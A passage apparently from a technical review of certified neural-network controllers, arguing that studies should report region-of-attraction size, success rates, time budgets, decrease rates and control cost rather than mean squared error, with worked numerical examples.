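| Control cost | Weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands along a trajectory | No study found |
| Error against a reference controller | Largest difference between the two commands over the region | No measurements found. Shamrai derives a bound for pruning but gives no experiments. |

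Results should include both the volume of the region of attraction and the share of runs that succeed. When Wu and colleagues used only the solver to find counterexamples in an ablation, the average area for the vehicle on a circular path fell from 8 or 9, depending on how training started, to 1.1. However, they count a failed run as zero, and only 10% of the runs succeeded, so the successful runs must have averaged about 11. The method failed more often but did not certify smaller regions when it worked.

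Comparisons should also use equal time budgets, because a larger region can take much longer to certify. For the pendulum, Wang and colleagues needed 24 minutes to train on a fixed box and 250 minutes when they also enlarged the region of attraction. A penalty that speeds up solving could allow a larger region in the same time, even if it slightly reduces the region at each stage.

The rate of decrease matters because a slow controller can pass the check. With $\epsilon_2 = 0.1$, $V$ is guaranteed to fall to 1% of its starting value within 44 steps, or 2.2 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step. With $\epsilon_2 = 0.01$, the same fall can take up to 459 steps, or 23 seconds. Designers usually fix $\epsilon_2$ in advance, so a successful proof does not show how much faster the controller might be. The rate also depends on $V$, so comparing actual performance requires simulations and the control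 cost.

Most of the penalty studies report test accuracy and mean squared error, which are weak substitutes for these measures. Many different controllers can stabilize the same machine, so a jointly trained controller has no single correct command to match at each state. An average error also doesn't show where the errors occur or how they accumulate in the closed loop.

Suppose a point moves by $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,\pi(x_t)$ on the interval from −1 to 1, and the reference controller is $\pi(x) = -x$. The controller $-x + 0.1$ has a mean squared error of 0.01, but the point settles at 0.1 instead of at the goal, 0. The controller $-0.5x$ has an error of 0.083, more than eight times as large, but it brings the point to the goal from every starting state.
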